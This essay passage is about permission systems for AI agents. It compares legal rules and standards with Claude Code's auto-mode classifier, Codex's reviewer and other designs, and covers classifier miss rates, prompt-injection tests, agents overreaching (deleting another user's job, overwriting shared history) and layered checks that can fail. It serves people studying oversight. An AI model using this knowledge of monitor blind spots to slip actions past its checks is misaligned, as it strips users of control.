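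A principal finds out sooner when an agent overestimates a step's significance than when it underestimates it. An agent that wrongly treats a step as major usually stops and asks, or leaves the work undone, which annoys the principal but alerts her. If it wrongly treats the step as minor, it sends her nothing. Zhang and colleagues open with an imagined user, Emily, who asks for suggestions about which emails to archive or delete and discovers that the agent has already acted on several. The deleted messages are only promotions, and she finds out by checking. Yue found out sooner because OpenClaw was posting each command to the chat on her phone.

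## How can fixed lines and judgment be combined?

An enforced rule misses cases its author didn't think of, and an agent that judges its own actions tends to underestimate how serious they are. Many laws handle a similar problem by using a number or a list to settle ordinary cases and leaving unusual ones to a judge.

### Hybrids in the law

Texas law requires drivers to go no faster than is reasonable and prudent. It also sets numerical speed limits, but exceeding one is only initial evidence that the speed was unreasonable, and the driver can try to show that it was safe in the conditions. This is called a rebuttable presumption. Few drivers will go to court over it, so the limit works much like a rule. The office manager could do the same by telling her agent to stop before any payment above $500 unless something she has written shows that she wants it. The $600 renewal would then go through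 if she had written that the agent should keep whatever the designers use.

A safe harbour protects people who meet its conditions without condemning those who don't. American companies must register the securities they sell, except in sales "not involving any public offering", a phrase that Congress didn't define. Under a Securities and Exchange Commission rule, a company is sure to qualify for this exception if it doesn't advertise the sale, sells to no more than 35 investors who lack the wealth or credentials to count as "accredited", and meets a few other conditions. A company that doesn't meet all these conditions can still argue that its sale wasn't public. An AI agent's allowlist becomes a safe harbour if somebody judges the actions that aren't on it, instead of refusing them all.

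Some laws keep a fixed line and add a test of purpose to stop people from exploiting it, as Congress did when it made structuring a crime. American tax law does this more broadly. A transaction can follow every rule in the tax code and still lose its tax benefits if it changes nothing about the taxpayer's position except her tax bill. But this can leave honest taxpayers less sure of the result even when they have followed every rule.

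Standards can also harden into rules as courts decide cases. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) describes how judges look for patterns in earlier decisions, so that each new case gives a vague test more content. This process can produce bad rules. In *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), the Supreme Court held that a driver who couldn't otherwise be sure that no train was near had to stop and get out to look. Seven years later, in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway*, the Court limited this rule because a train can arrive while the driver is walking back to his seat.

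### Claude Code's auto mode, layer by layer

Auto mode in Claude Code combines several of these devices. Ordinary code decides routine tool calls, and a permission classifier judges the rest. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans since 14 August 2026.

A built-in allowlist lets through actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching text. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because the programmer can review them later in her version history. Her own allow, ask and deny entries still apply, except that auto mode suspends allow entries broad enough to let the agent run any code. Many users have written such entries, and Anthropic concedes that its list of them is bound to be incomplete.

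The classifier handles shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and file changes beyond the project. It first compares the action with more than twenty block rules. These cover destroying data or sending it out, weakening security (for example by editing the agent's own permissions), relying on things the agent has no reason to trust, and skipping reviews or disturbing other people's work. It then checks a short list of exceptions, such as installing a package that the project already lists. Finally, it considers whether the user authorized the action. It is instructed to presume that anything the agent chose for itself is unauthorized until the user says otherwise.

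In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. Auto mode would block this, because the job might have belonged to someone else.

After a block, the agent can continue the task. It receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer way, not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or shuts down if no user is present.

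| Part of auto mode | Who or what applies it | Rule or standard |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in allowlist | Code | Rule |
| The user's own allow, ask and deny entries | Code | Rule |
| Free edits inside the project | Code | Rule |
| Block rules and their exceptions | Classifier | Rules in form, with terms that need judgment |
| Hard denials, such as sending secrets to an outside address | Classifier | Rule, once the classifier recognizes the case |
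| Whether the user authorized the action | Classifier | Standard |
| Limit of 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total | Code | Rule |

Like Kaplow's ban on "hazardous" substances, the block rules are hard to classify as rules or standards because Anthropic wrote them in advance, but someone still has to decide what counts as a "shared" resource or an "external" destination. By default the classifier trusts only the code repository in use, and a company can settle some of these questions itself by adding its own servers and storage to the trusted list.

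Companies have also added their own rules. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's account of three customers, reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, ban the most dangerous commands outright, including those that delete whole folders. An engineering manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Like the list of powers that an elderly woman must initial for her nephew, these rules depend on the kind of act, regardless of its size.

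### What the classifier doesn't receive

Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not what the agent wrote about its actions or the results its tools returned. Leaving out the agent's writing stops the agent from getting around a standard by making an action sound minor or by giving a persuasive excuse, such as that the user had implicitly approved the step earlier. Leaving out tool results protects the classifier from instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page or document.

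In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overreach. Anthropic thinks a shorter record is easier to read and contains less of the agent's framing. The classifier missed the fewest cases when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Suppose the office agent opens the database account and finds 4,000 customer records. That fact arrives as a tool result, so a classifier built this way would receive only "get our software subscriptions under control" and a call to cancel a plan, neither of which suggests danger. By August, Anthropic had supplied some of the missing facts through software checks, such as the one for unsaved work. These checks don't rely on what the agent reports, but somebody has to decide beforehand which facts they collect.

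Delegation between agents creates another gap because the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so whatever the second agent does looks authorized. Auto mode therefore runs the classifier when the first agent delegates the work, while the user's own words are still available for comparison, and again when the results come back.

### What a second look costs

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives only a yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, the second stage reads the same material and reasons through it before deciding. In March 2026 Anthropic reported how each arrangement performed on three sets of actions.

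| | Harmless actions wrongly blocked (10,000 by Anthropic staff) | Real overreach missed (52 cases) | Invented data leaks missed (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The limit of twenty blocks makes the first stage unusable on its own. At an error rate of 8.5%, mistaken blocks of harmless actions would use up the limit after about 235 reviewed actions, compared with about 5,000 at 0.4%.

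Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on what a wrong block costs. Suppose one action in 1,000 is overreach. Over 10,000 actions, the second stage prevents about 810 wrong blocks and lets through about one more case of overreach. If a wrong block costs only a five-cent retry, the second stage is worth having when the average case of overreach does less than about $40 of damage. If a wrong block costs $2 of a person's time, that threshold rises to about $1,550.

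The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, about nine of which were missed. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, because the cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. In one case, a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the shared history, which the user had not mentioned. In others, it treated approval of one action as permission for a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

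Anthropic could list the dangerous kinds of action in advance, but nobody can list all the ways a user might ask for one. Supreme Court justices have similar trouble with the major questions doctrine, where they disagree about how clearly Congress must authorize a major action.

### Later measurements

Anthropic has not published a newer result for the 52 cases. In August 2026 it reported the experiment in which auto mode blocked far more planted commands than paid testers did, and a comparison of real sessions from May and June. The comparison covered sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, from users who had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3%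 of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

These figures don't show that auto mode caused the difference. Users chose their own mode, and some leave auto mode for riskier work. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he checks each call by hand when he works on live infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions contain more chances to damage a live system, however good the checking is. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they would differ if the safety systems flagged the two kinds of session for different reasons. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

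Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting invented attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more facts about the project, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. On those unseen attacks, the revised classifier caught about half of the ones the original had missed and missed about 2% of the ones the original had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to be malicious, so the results are weak evidence of how well the classifier handles the more common problem of an eager agent acting on a vague instruction.

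### Codex and PegasusAI Studio

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, combines a sandbox, fixed policies and a choice of approval modes. In "Approve for me" mode, the sandbox boundary determines which actions need review, and an automatic reviewer judges each request for permissions outside it, such as internet access. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) shows that this reviewer receives more information than Claude Code's classifier, because it reads the agent's own messages and can open files. If the user asks the agent to run a project's tests, Codex's reviewer can look inside the test script before approving, whereas Claude Code's classifier cannot inspect the script further. But Codex's reviewer is also exposed to the agent's explanations, which Anthropic withholds from its classifier.

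Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two products on 72 attacks hidden in outside content, each tried ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 42 succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's reviewer. But even with the checks switched off, only 0.09% of the attacks on average succeeded against the latest Claude models, so the classifier had almost none left to stop. In Codex's "Full Access" mode, 137 of the 720 attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, so the reviewer appears to have prevented about 70% of them. The attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer.

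PegasusAI Studio helps scientists run large computations on shared machines. According to *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026), the system's agent may read anything relevant and edit files in the user's own project and data folders without asking. It must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home folder, because a change there could loosen its own permissions. It must always ask before submitting a computation to the shared machines, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

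This rule produces few questions because one submission can cover a lot of work. After two failed runs, an agent rebuilding an analysis of the first black-hole image launched 55 jobs with a third submission. All 55 succeeded, and the repair took less than an hour and two messages from the user.

The developers won't let the agent submit unasked until they have evidence that it can do so reliably. To collect that evidence, the software records what happens after each failed run and, when a new run finishes, asks the user whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem. The developers had no answers to report yet, and most users so far have been the developers themselves and their collaborators. The policy is a sensible starting point, but nobody has measured its benefits.

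### A threshold that rises with the stakes

A principal could also let the agent act on its own judgment but demand more certainty as the possible harm grows. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, call the set of actions that a principal has authorized in advance a "delegation envelope". An action falls inside the envelope if it is what the principal asked for, rests on acceptable evidence, uses a permitted method, and is one the agent has the authority to take. The agent acts inside the envelope, asks at the boundary, and refers the matter to someone else or does nothing outside it.

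In one example, an employee asks an agent to rebook a trip because a meeting has moved. The agent may act alone if the new flight is domestic, is in the same cabin and costs at most $200 more than the original. Outside those limits, it may reserve a fare, which is reversible, and draft the notification, but it needs approval to buy the ticket.

An agent often can't be certain that all four conditions hold, so Armesto and Kolb add a second version in which the agent acts only if the probability that they all hold reaches a threshold. The threshold never falls as severity rises. They don't specify the threshold, but the earlier test of when a question is worth asking suggests one. If c is again the cost of a question and H the harm from a wrong action, an agent with confidence p should act when p > 1 − c/H. The figures below are invented and assume a $2 question and a manager who always answers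 correctly.

| Action | Cost if wrong | Confidence needed | Agent's confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel an unused $15 plan | $15 | 86.7% | 97% | Go ahead |
| Renew last year's plan for $600, mostly refundable | $100 | 98% | 99% | Go ahead |
| Sign a three-year, $30,000 contract | $30,000 | 99.993% | 95% | Ask |
| Cancel the database plan | $50,000 | 99.996% | 97% | Ask |

The envelope gives the manager what she wants in all four cases, which no simple cap, list or flag did. But the result in the last case depends on the agent knowing about the customer records. If it thinks the only risk is the $50 trouble of signing up again, the threshold drops to 96% and it cancels the plan.

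The highest thresholds are also impossible to check in practice. To be reasonably sure that a model is right 99.996% of the time, the manager would need to check about 75,000 cases and find no errors. The agent must also meet all four conditions at once. If it is 99% sure of each, and the conditions are independent, it is only about 96% sure that all four hold. For the most serious actions, then, the threshold amounts to a rule that the agent must always ask.

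Existing predictions are much less certain than that. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) tested a model that predicts which data a user will let an agent share, based on the user's past decisions. It was right 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% when it answered only the cases it was more confident about. By the same arithmetic, a 5.6% error rate justifies acting without asking only when a mistake costs less than about $36.

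Developers can also tune a permission classifier to refuse high-risk permissions and grant low-risk ones. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* compared a small classifier trained for this job with Claude Haiku, a general model. The small classifier generally left less risk, but it removed a permission that the task needed in 21% of tasks, compared with 11% for Haiku. Permission to read databases accounted for 34% of the small classifier's remaining risk when the researchers weighted its errors by severity. Requiring the agent to always ask before reading a database would remove most of that risk and leave decisions about other permissions to the classifier.

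Armesto and Kolb propose a framework but present no data, and both are executives at a company that develops agent systems. They acknowledge that specifying everything can take so much work that a system becomes unusable.

### From one approval to a rule

Courts turn a standard into rules as their decisions accumulate, and software can try to do the same with a user's approvals. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for testing different ways of involving users in an agent's permissions, including an assistant that converts one decision into a broader rule. According to Yan, the paper's tests with simulated users showed that a rule suited to the first case may not fit a later one.

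Suppose the manager approves the $600 renewal of the designers' software. Her approval fits a rule allowing any renewal at last year's price, but also one allowing any payment to that vendor, any purchase for the designers, or any payment up to $600. If the vendor then offers a new $580 add-on, the last three rules allow it and the first doesn't. Caputo describes the same difficulty in law, where precedents may support several rules equally well and the judge has to choose among them by considering policy or principle.

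A judge, however, explains her decision, so later judges can learn which facts mattered, whereas a manager who clicks "approve" gives no reasons. Approvals alone are also weak evidence of where the limit is, because only a refusal shows that a candidate rule is too broad, and users seldom refuse. If some of those approvals were careless, an agent following the rule will repeat the mistakes without asking anyone.

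One remedy is to keep the rule close to the approved case. Yan mentions a system called Conleash, which reuses an approval only within set limits on the tool and the details of the call. It might let the same vendor charge the same amount again but would ask about anything else. A narrow rule seldom misfits, but it prevents fewer questions. The assistant could instead show the manager two or three candidate rules and ask which she meant, which takes longer but gives her a chance to supply the missing reason. She should be able to withdraw whatever rule results. Michael and Roesner found that most commercial agents let users change permissions they have already granted, while few of the systems researchers propose do.

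### Which layer decided?

Each added layer of checks has to work with all the others. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to building the software around a model, recommends that refusals always take precedence, so that no later layer can turn a "deny" or an "ask" into an "allow". Among the failures it lists is a hook, a small program that a user installs to check tool calls, that returns "allow" and overrides a deny rule. The guide also requires deny rules and other fixed refusals to come before every other check, but its own software doesn't yet do this.

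The guide recommends testing every combination of rule, mode, hook result and classifier result. Suppose the permission lists and a hook can each return four results (allow, ask, deny or no match), the software has four modes, and the classifier either flags the action or doesn't. That makes 128 combinations, and a user is unlikely to know what happens in more than a few.

Auto mode suspends broad allow entries, but they take effect again as soon as the user switches to another mode. A programmer who leaves auto mode to supervise sensitive work by hand may therefore get less protection, because any command that such an entry covers now runs without the classifier and without a prompt.

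Like Bucci and Lu, Soldani (2026) warns in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* against confusing instructions with enforced limits. He adds that users can remove even enforced limits unless the company sets them in a centrally managed policy.

When something goes wrong in a layered system, the principal has to find out which layer allowed it, because fixing the wrong one leaves the agent able to do the same thing again. Suppose the office agent cancels the database plan. If an allowlist entry for unused plans covered the cancellation, the manager would need to rewrite the entry. If the classifier treated her instruction as consent, she would need to give a clearer one. If the software applied a rule derived from something she approved in March, she would need to withdraw that rule.

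The practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* wanted to be able to work out afterwards what had happened, and the study recommends keeping what an agent may do separate from what the user asked for. A log showing which layer decided on each action would help with both. Soldani notes that Claude Code can export its permission decisions, each tagged with the user message that led to it. But a log may contain no reasoning for a harmful action that auto mode's classifier let through, because the classifier's first stage answers only yes or no, and most of the actions it reviews go no further.
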